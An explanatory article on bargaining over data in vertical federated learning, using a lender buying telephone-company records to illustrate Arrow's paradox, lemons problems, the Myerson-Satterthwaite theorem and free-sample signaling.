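# Bargaining over data whose value is unknown before it is used

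## What is being sold, and why its value is unknown beforehand

Firms that make predictions about people often lack data that another firm has already collected. A bank knows about its customers' loans but little about the rest of their lives, while a shop or a telephone company knows other things about the same people. Firms in different industries therefore trade such data, and in the deals described here the buyer wants a prediction model that makes fewer mistakes. The data are hard to price because neither firm can tell how much they will improve the model until someone has trained it on the combined data.

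A lender wants to predict which borrowers will default. Its own model has an accuracy of 0.80, so it is right about four borrowers in five. A telephone company serves the same people and offers two kinds of record, payment history (how often a customer paid the phone bill late, and by how many months) and location. Payment history would improve the lender's model by 5%, location by 2%, and the two together by 6%. Each 1% improvement is worth $20,000 to the lender, so payment history is worth $100,000, location $40,000, and the pair $120,000. These figures are invented, and neither firm knows the gains when they start to negotiate.

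Lenders have reasons to want such records. According to the Financial Inclusion Global Initiative's report *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion*, customers who pay for phone service after using it leave a stream of payments much like loan repayments. A phone that travels to the same place every working day suggests that its owner has a steady job.

### How two firms train one model

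A *feature* is a recorded attribute that goes into a model, such as months of late phone bills. The *label* is the outcome the model learns to predict, here whether a past borrower repaid. The lender has the labels and some features, while the telephone company has only features. A *feature bundle* is any set of features that the telephone company offers in one deal.

The telephone company could send the lender a file if privacy law allowed it and the company didn't mind losing control of the copy. *Vertical federated learning* lets the two firms train a model on both sets of features while each keeps its raw records. In a table with one row per customer and one column per feature, the firms would hold different columns for the same rows. Two banks with the same columns for different customers would be a "horizontal" case, which works quite differently. The survey *Vertical Federated Learning*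 (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure, which goes like this for the lender and the telephone company.

1. **Matching records.** The firms find the customers they have in common by private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that reveals the shared identifiers and keeps the rest of each list hidden. Phone numbers can serve as the identifiers.
2. **Joint training.** Each firm runs its own part of the model on its own columns. The telephone company's part turns each borrower's records into a few numbers, and the company sends the lender those numbers instead of the records. The lender combines them with the output of its own part, predicts who will default and compares the predictions with the labels. It then works out how a small change in each number would have changed the error, and sends that information (the gradient) back. Both firms adjust their parts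 and move on to the next batch of borrowers, until the error stops falling.
3. **Joint prediction.** When a new applicant arrives, the lender needs the telephone company again, because part of the model sits on the telephone company's computers.

The numbers exchanged in training can leak information about customers, so the firms may encrypt them or add noise. After training, the firms may predict jointly, but *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, also covers training that leaves a party able to predict alone. The difference matters to a seller because, under joint prediction, it can stop supplying a buyer that stops paying.

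A deal can fail simply because too few records match. Wu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice*, looked for potential partners in a public collection of 100,000 databases by comparing every pair within samples of 1,000. Only 0.2% of the pairs matched in full and 3.5% in part. Another 70.9% had some features in common but no exactly matching records, and 25.4% had no features in common. These databases come from Wikidata and their tables average 118 rows, so they are a poor guide to the customer files of a bank and a telephone company, which may well have phone numbers in common. Even so, partial overlap reduces the value of the data. If only half of the lender's borrowers are subscribers, a 6% improvement on that half is roughly a 3% improvement overall.

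### Performance gain and the money it is worth

Cui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Bargaining-based Approach for Feature Trading in Vertical Federated Learning*, measure what the buyer gets by the relative improvement of its model. If M₀ is the model's performance without the seller's features and M its performance with them, the *performance gain* is

ΔG = (M − M₀) / M₀

For measures where lower is better, such as an error rate, the sign of the gain flips. With a baseline accuracy of M₀ = 0.80, payment history raises accuracy to 0.84, location to 0.816, and both together to 0.848. The 5% relative gain from payment history is four percentage points of accuracy, so the two firms should agree on which figure they mean before they write a contract.

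The *utility rate*, u, is the amount of money one unit of performance gain is worth to the buyer. The lender's rate is $20,000 per percentage point, and the bundle's gross value is u × ΔG. This formula simplifies by treating every point as worth the same, which is only roughly true because a lender earns nothing from a better prediction that changes none of its decisions.

### Why neither firm knows the gain

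The simplest reason is that each firm holds only half of what it would need to find out the value. The lender has labels but can't see the phone records, while the telephone company has the records but no labels. As Liu and colleagues point out, a party without labels can neither train nor test a model by itself, so two firms that have just met can learn the gain only by training together. Pricing by results has the same problem. *Data Pricing for Graph Neural Networks without Pre-purchased Inspection* (2025) describes a common limitation of earlier schemes, which often train on the entire dataset before they compensate the data's owners.

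Could the telephone company go by what its records did for an earlier customer? Only loosely, because the gain belongs to the pairing of data and model. Cui and colleagues simulated deals on three public datasets, splitting the columns of each between an imaginary buyer and an imaginary seller. They tried two kinds of model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a small neural network. With the gains known in advance, the deals settled at these average gains:

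| Dataset and prediction | Buyer's / seller's features | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic: did the passenger survive? | 10 / 19 | 17% | 21% |
| Credit: will the cardholder default? | 9 / 21 | 1% | 2% |
| Adult: does the person earn over $50,000? | 52 / 36 | 3% | 4% |

The neural network gained more from the seller's features than the random forest did on all three datasets, and the proportional gap was widest on the credit data. Those data cover 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan and are the closest of the three to the lender's problem, but they show the smallest gains. The random forest's gain on them was about 0.55% in a run reported more precisely. Both halves of the credit data came from one card company's file, so the gain could be larger or smaller for a real lender and a real telephone company, which are in different industries.

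What the buyer already knows matters at least as much as its choice of model. The economics of information has an exact statement of this, which Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021), in *Information markets and nonmarkets*, set out in a handbook chapter. The value of a signal is the payoff the buyer can expect by choosing its best action after seeing the signal, minus the payoff it can expect by choosing without it:

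V = Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ θᵢ πᵢₖ uᵢⱼ − maxⱼ Σᵢ θᵢ uᵢⱼ

Here θᵢ is the probability the buyer already assigns to state i (the applicant will repay or default), πᵢₖ is the probability of signal k in that state, and uᵢⱼ is the payoff from action j (lend or refuse) in that state.

A hypothetical example shows how much the value of data can depend on θ. A loan earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if not, and a refusal earns nothing. A warning flag built from phone records marks 80% of the people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. One lender puts the chance of default at 5%. It would earn an average of $50 per applicant by lending to everybody and $76.50 by refusing the flagged ones, so the flag is worth $26.50 per applicant. A second lender has already screened its applicants well and faces a default rate of 1%. Lending to flagged applicants is still profitable for it on average,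 so it would ignore the flag and gain nothing from having it.

Only the buyer knows θ, and the seller may not even be able to tell whether its data are new to the buyer. According to IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code*, a review of data for lending, transaction records look traditional in one setting and "alternative" in another, and part of their value comes from how a firm processes and uses them.

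A feature's value also depends on which other features the lender has. Payment history alone adds 5 points and location alone adds 2, but together they add only 6, presumably because people with steady jobs also tend to pay their phone bills. Location is therefore worth $40,000 to a lender that buys nothing else and $20,000 to one that already has payment history. Payment history is worth $100,000 alone and $80,000 to a lender that already has location. A seller that charged the stand-alone value for each would ask $140,000 for a pair worth $120,000.

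Two features can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. The amount a customer was billed and the amount the customer paid may each predict default poorly, but the difference between them is an unpaid debt. Someone who tested the two columns separately would discard both. Testing every combination avoids this mistake but soon becomes impractical. The seller's 19 features in the Titanic experiment make 524,287 possible bundles, and each needs its own training run.

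Even if somebody measured the gain, the telephone company could not work out what the lender would pay, because the utility rate depends on the size of the loan book, the margins and what the lender does with a prediction, all of which are business secrets. To a lender a tenth of the size, with a rate of $2,000 per point, the same six points are worth $12,000. The rate can also fall after the sale. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, note that the value of data to one user depends on who else has them, and in a competitive business a rival with the same records takes away part of the advantage.

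The telephone company may know that its records are accurate and complete and still have no idea whether they are worth six points to this lender or none. This differs from the standard example of a market with poor information, the used car, where the owner knows the car's faults and won't disclose them. Buyers who fear a bad car offer less, owners of good cars stop selling, and the bad ones are left. Cui and colleagues make the same contrast with ordinary bargaining, where the seller's better knowledge of the goods puts it in a position to lead. The remedies for used cars mostly work by revealing what the seller knows, so they help much less when the seller doesn't know the value either.

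### Arrow's paradox and a reply to it

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) observed that a buyer can't know the value of information until they have it, and by then the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost". Economists call this *Arrow's information paradox*. A lender that has read the payment histories can't return what it has learned the way a shopper can return a chair after inspecting it.

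Arrow argued that a buyer might still decide using the average past value of that class of information, and that this leads to bad purchasing decisions. Suppose the phone records are worth $120,000 to one lender, $30,000 to a second and nothing to a third, and all three know only the average, $50,000. At a price of $60,000 none of them buys, although the first would have gained $60,000. At $40,000 all three buy, and the second and third lose money.

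Data are *experience goods*, goods whose value the buyer discovers by using them, like a novel or a film. Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas suggest in *Markets for data* (2020) that data may be credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Lending gives some support to this view. The lender can measure a gain on past loans as soon as training ends, but it must wait months or years to find out whether the gain holds for new borrowers, and by then the economy may have changed.

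Vertical federated learning weakens half of the paradox, that a buyer who has tried the information already has it. The lender can run a trial without ever receiving the telephone company's records, and under joint prediction it can't go on using them without the company. Arrow noted that the paradox would be no problem if the seller could keep its rights over the use of the information. The protection is imperfect, since Liu and colleagues list a range of attacks by which the party with the labels can reconstruct the other party's features. The other half of the paradox remains, because the lender still has to train a model before it knows what it is paying for.

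A more thorough objection comes from Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*. People buy news, weather forecasts and financial information every day, often with no enforceable property right behind them, so something in the paradox must be too strong. Leppälä's answer is that a seller can usually describe information without giving it away. The buyer then knows what the information would be worth if it is right, and is unsure only about the seller. The most that the buyer will pay is a product:

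highest price = relevance × capability × reliability

*Relevance* is how much correct information is worth to the buyer, *capability* is the probability that the seller has it, and *reliability* is the probability that the seller will hand it over honestly. A good reputation or a visible investment in research raises the buyer's estimate of capability, which raises the price.

The same reasoning explains why buyers who resell don't always ruin the market. If the customers are rival firms, a firm that passes on the information truthfully helps a competitor. Its rivals therefore don't trust it to do so, and the original seller keeps its customers. This result depends on Leppälä's assumption that a seller with nothing to gain from lying will tell the truth. Without that assumption, no trade occurs in the model.

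This is a good reply to Arrow, but it helps the lender less. Suppose that the telephone company has a capability of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.9. If the lender knew that the pair of features was worth $120,000, it would pay up to $102,600. But the lender doesn't know the relevance. "Twenty-four months of bill payments" describes the data fully and honestly, yet the lender can't tell from it whether the gain is six points or zero. The lender can use an average relevance instead, but that brings back Arrow's bad purchases. Koutroumpis and colleagues add that reputation systems may not be enough when the sellers themselves don't know the quality of their data, because even an honest seller can't disclose a number it doesn't have.

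### One price for everything, agreed in advance

It is hard to say how much of this trade goes on. In 2022, Liu and colleagues described strong growth in commercial projects, including joint advertising models at Tencent and ByteDance and a risk model that the Chinese bank WeBank built with an invoice agency. A little over two years later, Wu and colleagues found that very few systems had reached real use. They may both be right if a few large firms account for most of the trade.

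Open data marketplaces have done badly. Microsoft closed its Azure DataMarket in 2017 after seven poor years, and Koutroumpis and colleagues describe large data suppliers such as Acxiom and Bloomberg as negotiating a separate contract with each customer. A telephone company can also avoid the joint model by selling lenders a finished credit score. FIGI's example is KT, South Korea's largest operator, which produces the score from its subscribers' records.

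Where firms do train together, there is usually one buyer and one seller. Cui and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, report that the seller mostly names a single price, the buyer takes every feature on offer, and the two agree on this before any training, but they give no figures for how common this is. The firms then have only one contract and one price to negotiate, and they avoid expensive computation for a deal that may fall through. But because they set the price before training, it can't reflect the gain from training together.

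Suppose that the telephone company asks $130,000 for both kinds of record and the lender, guessing at their value, accepts. The lender has overpaid by $10,000. It would have done better to buy only payment history for $90,000, because location adds just $20,000 to the value of payment history, but a single price for both gives it no way to leave location out. Or suppose that the telephone company asks $50,000 because its last customer paid that much. It has then undercharged by as much as $70,000, and it won't find out unless the lender tells it. Cui and colleagues propose that the two firms instead negotiate over bundles in rounds, with a payment that depends on the measured gain.

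Overpayment and underpayment only move money from one firm to the other, at least at first, but when a worthwhile deal doesn't happen, the firms lose what they could have gained together. A smaller lender with a utility rate of $5,000 per point would gain $30,000 from the same records. It would not buy them at a fixed price of $50,000, even if supplying them cost the telephone company no more than $10,000.

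## Working out what each side knows

Before the lender and the telephone company discuss a price, each should list what it doesn't know and who might know it, because the right remedy for each gap depends on both.

### Listing the unknowns

A deal for features has five main unknowns. *Quality* is whether the records are accurate, complete and up to date. *Fit* is how much records of that quality would improve this buyer's model. The *utility rate* is how much money each unit of improvement is worth to the buyer. The other two unknowns are the seller's *costs* of supplying the data and its *reserve price*, the lowest terms it will accept. The reserve price covers those costs and anything else the seller gives up by selling.

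Quality and fit are easy to confuse, and even quality can depend on the buyer. *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026) models a seller whose data can be precise for one buyer and noisy for another, and whose cost of supplying the data also varies with the buyer.

For each unknown, a firm can go through three steps.

1. Write down who knows it now, and how precisely.
2. If nobody knows it, find out who could measure it and what that would cost.
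3. Work out whether the answer would change anybody's decision.

Checking data before buying it can save a buyer a lot of money. Suppose a telephone company asks $50,000 for records that are equally likely to be worth $100,000 or $20,000 to a lender, and nobody knows which. Buying without checking earns the lender $10,000 on average. Checking first and buying only if the records are worth $100,000 earns it $25,000 on average, so a check is worth up to $15,000. If the telephone company asked only $15,000, a check would be worth nothing, because the lender would profit from buying the records either way.

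For the lender and the telephone company, the list might look like this.

| Unknown | Who knows it at the start | Who could find out | What finding out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | The telephone company, in part | The telephone company, by auditing its records; the lender, from a sample | Staff time, and whatever the sample gives away |
| Fit with the lender's task | Nobody | The two firms together, by training a model | Computing, engineering and legal approval for a trial |
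| Utility rate | The lender | The telephone company, roughly, from the lender's accounts and offers | Time, and mistakes in the price |
| Seller's costs | The telephone company, roughly | Its own engineers and lawyers | A legal and technical review |
| Reserve price | The telephone company | The lender, by making offers | Time, and the risk that talks fail |

The second column shows who ought to know each item, though they may not actually know it. A telephone company may never have audited its billing records, and a lender may never have worked out how much a percentage point of accuracy earns it. Either firm would do well to work out the answers in its own rows before turning to the other's.

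### Why data that cost nothing to copy have a reserve price

Copying data costs almost nothing, and many firms can use the same data at once. Zhang and colleagues list both among the properties that distinguish data from land, labor and capital. These properties make it puzzling that a telephone company would turn down $1,000 for its records.

Cui and colleagues give each bundle a reserve price in two parts, a minimum base payment and a minimum payment per unit of performance gain. They suggest that larger bundles may have higher reserve prices because they cost more to collect. Sellers may take into account money they have already spent on collection, though in principle it shouldn't affect whether they sell now. *Neither Consent nor Property* (Zhang and Zhu, 2025), a study of data deals in China, describes a platform that objected to offers because they didn't cover what it had already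 spent gathering and organizing its content.

A sale also brings new costs. Somebody has to extract and clean the records, negotiate the agreement and get approval from every department that could object. Privacy law can add far larger costs. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, the power of the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, to order fines. The case concerned a combined $100 million in penalties against AT&T and Verizon for failing to safeguard customers' location data (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies*). Law360's *Justices Back FCC's Power To Impose Fines* puts the total for the three largest US carriers at nearly $200 million. The Court also found that the orders didn't in themselves create a duty to pay, so a carrier can contest a fine before paying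 it.

Even a small chance of such a fine can change which data a seller should bundle. If selling location data brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 million fine, the expected cost would be $50,000, which is more than location data is worth to the lender even on its own. The telephone company should then sell only payment history, even though location data would improve the lender's model.

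Selling data can also help a rival. A telephone company with its own lending business would be helping a competitor identify its best customers, so it would want a price that at least covered the profit it expected to lose.

A buyer may also resell the data. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models a market in which anyone who buys information can sell it on. Even a seller that starts with a monopoly earns a substantial profit from at most one buyer, because its further earnings fall toward zero once one buyer has the information. If two other lenders would each have paid $30,000 and the first sale prevents both deals, the telephone company's reserve price has to include $60,000. Ali and colleagues also find that the seller can earn as much as it would under a ban on resale if it collects payment from all the buyers before releasing anything. Vertical federated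 learning reduces the risk of resale in a different way, because the lender never holds a copy of the records.

### When the seller knows the quality

Suppose half of all telephone companies keep clean billing records and half keep bad ones. Clean records are worth $100,000 to the lender and bad ones $20,000. A company with clean records could build a credit score from them and sell that instead, so its reserve price is $70,000. Bad records have no other use, so their reserve price is zero. Each company knows which kind it has, but the lender doesn't.

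Clean records are worth $30,000 more to the lender than to their owner, and bad records $20,000 more. But the lender can't tell them apart, so it will pay at most their average value, $60,000. Companies with clean records reject that price, so a lender that offers it gets only bad records and overpays by $40,000. Once it realizes this, it will offer no more than $20,000. It could get clean records by offering $70,000, but it would also get bad ones and lose $10,000 on average. The clean records therefore go unsold, and the average gain from a meeting between the two firms is $10,000 instead of the possible $25,000.

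*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) makes this argument with used cars, and its example has a worse outcome. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At any price p in that range, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. Buyers therefore refuse every price, and no cars are sold, although each car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner.

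The severity of the problem depends on the share of companies with clean records. If at least five in eight of the telephone companies have them, the average value reaches $70,000 and everybody trades.

Akerlof's argument also depends on reserve prices rising with quality. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (2025) makes explicit that sellers of worse goods have lower reserve prices and are keener to trade. This is almost always true of cars, because the seller of a better car gives up a better car, but a telephone company still has its records after selling them. If its clean records had a reserve price of $10,000 instead of $70,000, the lender could offer $50,000, receive both kinds and still make $10,000 on average. The problem Akerlof describes is therefore a serious threat to a data market only where sellers lose more by selling better data, as they do when they have their own product to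 protect or expect to lose other customers.

Economists call values *interdependent* when something one side knows would change what the deal is worth to the other. The lender's valuation depends on what the telephone company knows about its records. A seller's valuation can also depend on what the buyer knows. Kartik and Zhong (2025), in *Lemonade from Lemons*, study a seller that names a price without knowing its own cost of selling, because that cost depends on the goods' value to the buyer, which the buyer may know better.

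With the same numbers, suppose the lender has tested the records and the telephone company doesn't know whether they are clean. If the company asks $20,000, the lender buys whatever the quality, and the company gives up records worth $35,000 to it on average. If it asks $50,000, the lender buys only clean records, which the company could have used to earn $70,000. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) describes how a seller must revise its estimate of quality upward when an informed buyer accepts an offer. The telephone company's best choice is to ask $100,000. Clean records then sell and bad ones don't, which is the opposite of Akerlof's result, and the average gain is $15,000 out of a possible $25,000.

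### When each side knows only its own value

Now suppose a trial has settled both quality and fit. Both firms know the records add six points, but the lender's utility rate and the telephone company's reserve price are still secret. The lender would like to understate its interest, and the telephone company would like to overstate its costs.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can fully overcome this. Their theorem assumes that:

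- one seller has one indivisible object and faces one buyer;
- each knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own;
- each value can fall anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap;
- both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about average profit;
- no outsider subsidizes the deal.

Under these conditions, no procedure can be *incentive compatible*, *individually rational* and *ex post efficient* all at once. In an incentive compatible procedure, telling the truth is each side's best choice if the other side tells the truth. In an individually rational procedure, neither side expects to lose by taking part, however much it values the object. In an ex post efficient procedure, the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

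The theorem holds even when bargainers can lie, so it covers haggling and sealed bids as well as procedures that ask for the truth directly. This is because, in any bargaining game, a broker could ask each side for its true value in confidence and then play that side's strategy for it. If these are the strategies the two sides would have settled on themselves, neither has a reason to lie to the broker, and the result is the same as in the original game.

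The simplest example shows why making every worthwhile trade happen requires outside money. Let the lender's value v and the telephone company's cost c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for $100,000. The possible gain from trade, averaged over all meetings, is 1/6. If every worthwhile trade happens, a lender that slightly understates its value loses only deals with almost nothing to gain, and it may pay less in all the others. To remove this temptation, the procedure must leave a lender with value v an expected profit of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all lenders. By the same reasoning, a telephone company with cost c must expect at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. The two sides together need 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6. An outsider would have to put in the other 1/6, as much as the whole gain from trade.

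Without a subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure trades only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Writing x for the gap between the two, and using the fact that a positive gap of size x has density 1 − x:

possible gains = ∫₀¹ x(1 − x) dx = 1/6

gains achieved = ∫ from 1/4 to 1 of x(1 − x) dx = 9/64

share achieved = (9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%

The firms trade in 9/32 of all meetings, although trade would be worthwhile in half of them. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals but lose only 16% of the potential gains, because the deals that fail are the least valuable.

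A simple game achieves this optimum. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In an equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson had found earlier, the buyer bids (2/3)v + 1/12 and the seller asks (2/3)c + 1/4. If a lender values the records at $80,000 and a telephone company has a cost of $40,000, the lender bids $61,667, the telephone company asks $51,667, and they trade at $56,667. If the lender's value is $60,000, it bids only $48,333, so the deal fails and the firms lose the $20,000 they could have shared.

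The theorem is less discouraging for data than it sounds, because its assumptions don't always hold. If the lender's value is never below $60,000 and the telephone company's cost is never above $40,000, the intervals don't overlap and both sides will always accept a fixed price of $50,000. This may often be the case for data that are cheap to supply. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. The rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" then produces every worthwhile trade.

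Assuming a single object is another simplification, since a telephone company sells several features. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa (2026) starts from the theorem and studies negotiations over several assets at once, such as overlapping patents.

### When neither side knows the gain

Suppose the telephone company in the earlier example has never audited its billing records, the lender has never tested them, and both think the records are equally likely to be clean or bad. The records are then worth $60,000 to the lender on average, and giving them up costs the telephone company $35,000 on average. Any price between those two figures suits both firms. At $47,500, each expects to make $12,500, and together they get the full $25,000 expected gain from the trade.

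With the same records, the two firms were left with $10,000 when the seller was informed and $15,000 when the buyer was. They do better than in either case when neither knows what the records are worth. Akerlof makes the same point about cars, where buyers and sellers who have the same estimate of each car's quality trade at an expected price. Kartik and Zhong's seller likewise earns the same on average whether both sides know everything or neither knows anything.

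That last result assumes that trade is worthwhile whatever the quality of the records. If bad records cost the telephone company $30,000 to supply, selling them would waste $10,000. The firms would still trade without knowing the quality, because the average value exceeds the average cost, but their average gain would be $10,000. If they knew the quality and traded only good records, it would be $15,000.

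Deals fail, first of all, because people fear losses. At $47,500 the lender has an even chance of losing $27,500, and the manager who signed the contract may have to explain it. Akerlof, like Myerson and Satterthwaite, leaves this out by assuming that people care only about averages. Suppose both firms count a dollar lost as heavily as two dollars gained. The most the lender will pay falls from $60,000 to about $46,667, and the least the telephone company will accept rises from $35,000 to the same amount. That is then the only price both firms will accept, and if either were any more cautious, they could not agree on a price.

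Biased estimates do the same damage. If the telephone company believes its records are 80% likely to be clean, it expects to give up $56,000 by selling them and won't accept less. If the lender puts the chance at 30%, it will pay at most $44,000. They could have made a deal if both had believed 80% or both had believed 30%. A seller that is proud of its data and a buyer that has bought disappointing data before could easily disagree by this much.

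The third obstacle is the utility rate, which the lender knows even when nobody knows the gain. Suppose the lender and the telephone company both expect a gain of three points, and supplying the records costs the telephone company $10,000. A large lender with a rate of $20,000 per point would pay up to $60,000, and a smaller one with a rate of $5,000 would pay up to $15,000. If the telephone company thinks the two kinds of lender are equally likely, it earns $25,000 on average by asking $60,000, and only $5,000 by asking $15,000. It therefore asks for $60,000, and a smaller lender doesn't get the records. Kartik and Zhong treat this as the ordinary problem of a monopolist that can't see what its customers would pay.

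### Evidence from hospital data

Zhang and Zhu, law researchers at Peking University, argue that the Chinese market for hospital data works much like this. Firms that want records to train medical AI can't check beforehand how complete the records are or how many rare diseases they include, and the hospitals often don't know what their data would do for a particular model. Buyers therefore price the data by the hospital's official rank.

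The habit affects how firms search as well as what they pay. A start-up may spend a long time trying to persuade one department head at a top hospital, and if that fails, it often starts again elsewhere instead of combining data from several lesser hospitals. Buyers ask for samples, but a small sample can't show how well the full dataset covers rare cases.

During fieldwork between 2022 and 2025, one of the two researchers spent four months working at the Shanghai Data Exchange's research institute, advised two AI start-ups as a lawyer, and conducted more than 30 interviews with buyers, intermediaries, exchange staff and data holders, some of whom were found through university connections. This gave the researcher close contact with a secretive market, but completed deals for the most sensitive data were scarce, and only one of the start-ups dealt in medical data. The evidence is mainly about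 how people in the trade describe their choices, and it doesn't include actual prices that could show how much extra a top hospital earns.

Zhang and Zhu's statistical estimates don't fill that gap, because they come from a language model. The researchers told DeepSeek to act as the head of data procurement at an AI company and choose 24 times between two datasets or neither. It favored higher-ranked hospitals. But each option showed only the amount of data, the hospital's rank, the price and the distance, so rank was the only clue to quality, and a buyer that preferred to judge the dataset itself could not do so. Zhang and Zhu defend the method by citing a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but tended to exaggerate their size. The replication gives some support for the direction of the hospital-rank effect but very little for its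 size.

The simulated sellers' responses contradict part of the fieldwork. In the interviews, top hospitals wanted more for their data because they had better in-house uses for it, more people who had to sign off and more to fear from a scandal about selling patient records. When DeepSeek played the head of a hospital, rank made no clear difference to the reserve price. Stricter enforcement of the law did raise it, and one step up in enforcement had about four times the effect of one step up in the risk of harm.

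The interviews are still good reason to believe that buyers rely on reputation when they can't judge the data. But a telephone company's good reputation is evidence that its data is of high quality, not that the data suits the lender's needs.

### Choosing a remedy

Most deals combine several of these situations. The telephone company knows something about quality, nobody knows the fit, and only the lender knows the utility rate. The firms should be careful about the order in which they resolve these unknowns. If they run a trial, either both or neither should see the result. If only the lender sees it, the firms go from being equally uninformed to having an informed buyer, a change that cut their average gain from $25,000 to $15,000 in the example.

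One of the remedies below is a *private appraisal*, which measures what the data would add to a model without showing either side the other's data. Another is a *contingent payment*, which depends on a result that the firms measure after they have used the data.

| Situation | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The seller knows the quality, and better data have a higher reserve price | Good data go unsold | Reveal the quality through an audit, a guarantee or a free sample |
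| The buyer knows the value, and the seller's cost depends on it | The seller asks a high price, and low-value deals fail | Show the seller the test result, or use a contingent payment |
| Each side knows only its own value | Deals with small gains fail | Let both name a price and split the difference, or hold an auction if there are rival sellers |
| Neither side knows the gain, but they agree on the odds and can bear a loss | Nothing stops the deal | Trade at an expected price |
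| Neither side knows the gain, and at least one fears a loss | The range of acceptable prices shrinks or disappears | Use a contingent payment |
| Neither side knows the gain, and they disagree on the odds | The seller's lowest price exceeds the buyer's highest | Run a private appraisal, or use a contingent payment |
| Neither side knows the gain, and only the buyer knows the utility rate | The seller prices out buyers with low rates | Negotiate in rounds, so that offers reveal something about the rate |

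## Letting the buyer try a sample

A telephone company with clean billing records loses sales when the lender can't tell them from bad ones. One remedy is to let the lender check a few records before it makes an offer. Zhang and colleagues call it *information signaling* when a seller reveals part of its data to change what the buyer believes and so earn more. But some sellers do better by refusing to reveal any data before the sale.

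### What ten free records reveal

Suppose the lender is a bank, so it can see on some customers' statements the day they paid their phone bills. It asks the telephone company for ten of those payment dates and compares them with the statements. The errors have a variance of 1 in clean records, where a typical date is about a day off, and 4 in bad records, where it is about two days off. The lender thinks the two kinds are equally likely. The ten errors turn out to have a variance of 1.5.

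The lender now needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable this result is with clean records than with bad ones. For m records with normally distributed errors and a sample variance of S², *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* gives the formula, where σ_L² is the lower variance and σ_H² the higher:

Λ = (σ_H² / σ_L²)^((m − 1)/2) × exp(−(σ_H² − σ_L²)(m − 1)S² / (2σ_H²σ_L²))

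Λ = 4^4.5 × exp(−(3 × 9 × 1.5) / 8) = 512 × exp(−5.0625) ≈ 3.24

The lender started at even odds, so the chance that the records are clean rises to 3.24/4.24, or about 76%. The earlier sale failed because the lender would pay only $60,000 and the owner of clean records wanted at least $70,000. With the same values, the lender would now pay up to about $81,000, which is enough for the sale to go through.

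A worse sample can do as much harm. If the ten errors had a variance of 3, the chance that the records are clean would fall to 2%. A variance below about 1.85 raises that chance, and a higher one lowers it. Bad records would still produce a variance below that level about one time in ten, and clean records would produce one above it about one time in eighteen. With more records, the same variance is stronger evidence. A variance of 1.5 would raise the chance of clean records to 63% in a sample of five, and to 98% in a sample of thirty.

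The formula assumes that the sample records are drawn at random from the data the lender will later buy, not chosen by the telephone company. If a company with bad records could draw ten batches of ten and hand over the best one, its chance of a flattering sample would rise from about 10% to 65%. The lender should therefore pick the customers itself, after the company has fixed the dataset. The company could still supply worse data after the sale, so the lender will also need to check what it receives.

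The test also misses errors that are the same in every record. If the telephone company recorded every payment exactly three days late, the errors would have no variance and the records would look perfect, so the lender should also check the average error. The lender can't judge quality by how much a feature varies between customers either, because those differences help it predict default.

### Why every seller may refuse

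One might expect a company that trusts its data to let buyers try a sample. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan work out when it would, using a game with several sellers and a buyer who wants to estimate some quantity.

1. Each seller decides how many free records it will give every buyer, up to some maximum. It doesn't yet know how good its data will be for any particular buyer.
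2. A buyer arrives, and each seller learns the quality of its data for that buyer and its cost per record.
3. The sellers hand over the free records and state their costs, which they may exaggerate. The buyer works out how likely each seller's data are to be good.
4. The buyer holds a procurement auction and buys further records from the winner.

The buyer may use the free records only to judge quality and must leave them out of its final estimate. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues justify this restriction by pointing to trial licenses that forbid other uses.

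A seller that commits to free records runs two risks. The first is that the sample shows its data are poor for this buyer, and it loses a sale it might have won. The second is that a good sample can cost it money, because a buyer that trusts the data needs fewer records to reach the accuracy it wants. In the model, the number of records the buyer purchases from a given winner is proportional to the square root of the variance the buyer expects. In the lender's example, the sample cuts the expected variance from 2.5 to about 1.7, so a winning seller would sell 17% fewer records than if it had won without a sample.

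Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any number of sellers, these risks can outweigh the benefit, so that no seller offers a sample. This happens only when the gap between good and poor data is large. The buyer can't infer anything about quality from a refusal in this game, because the seller chose its policy before it knew how good its data was.

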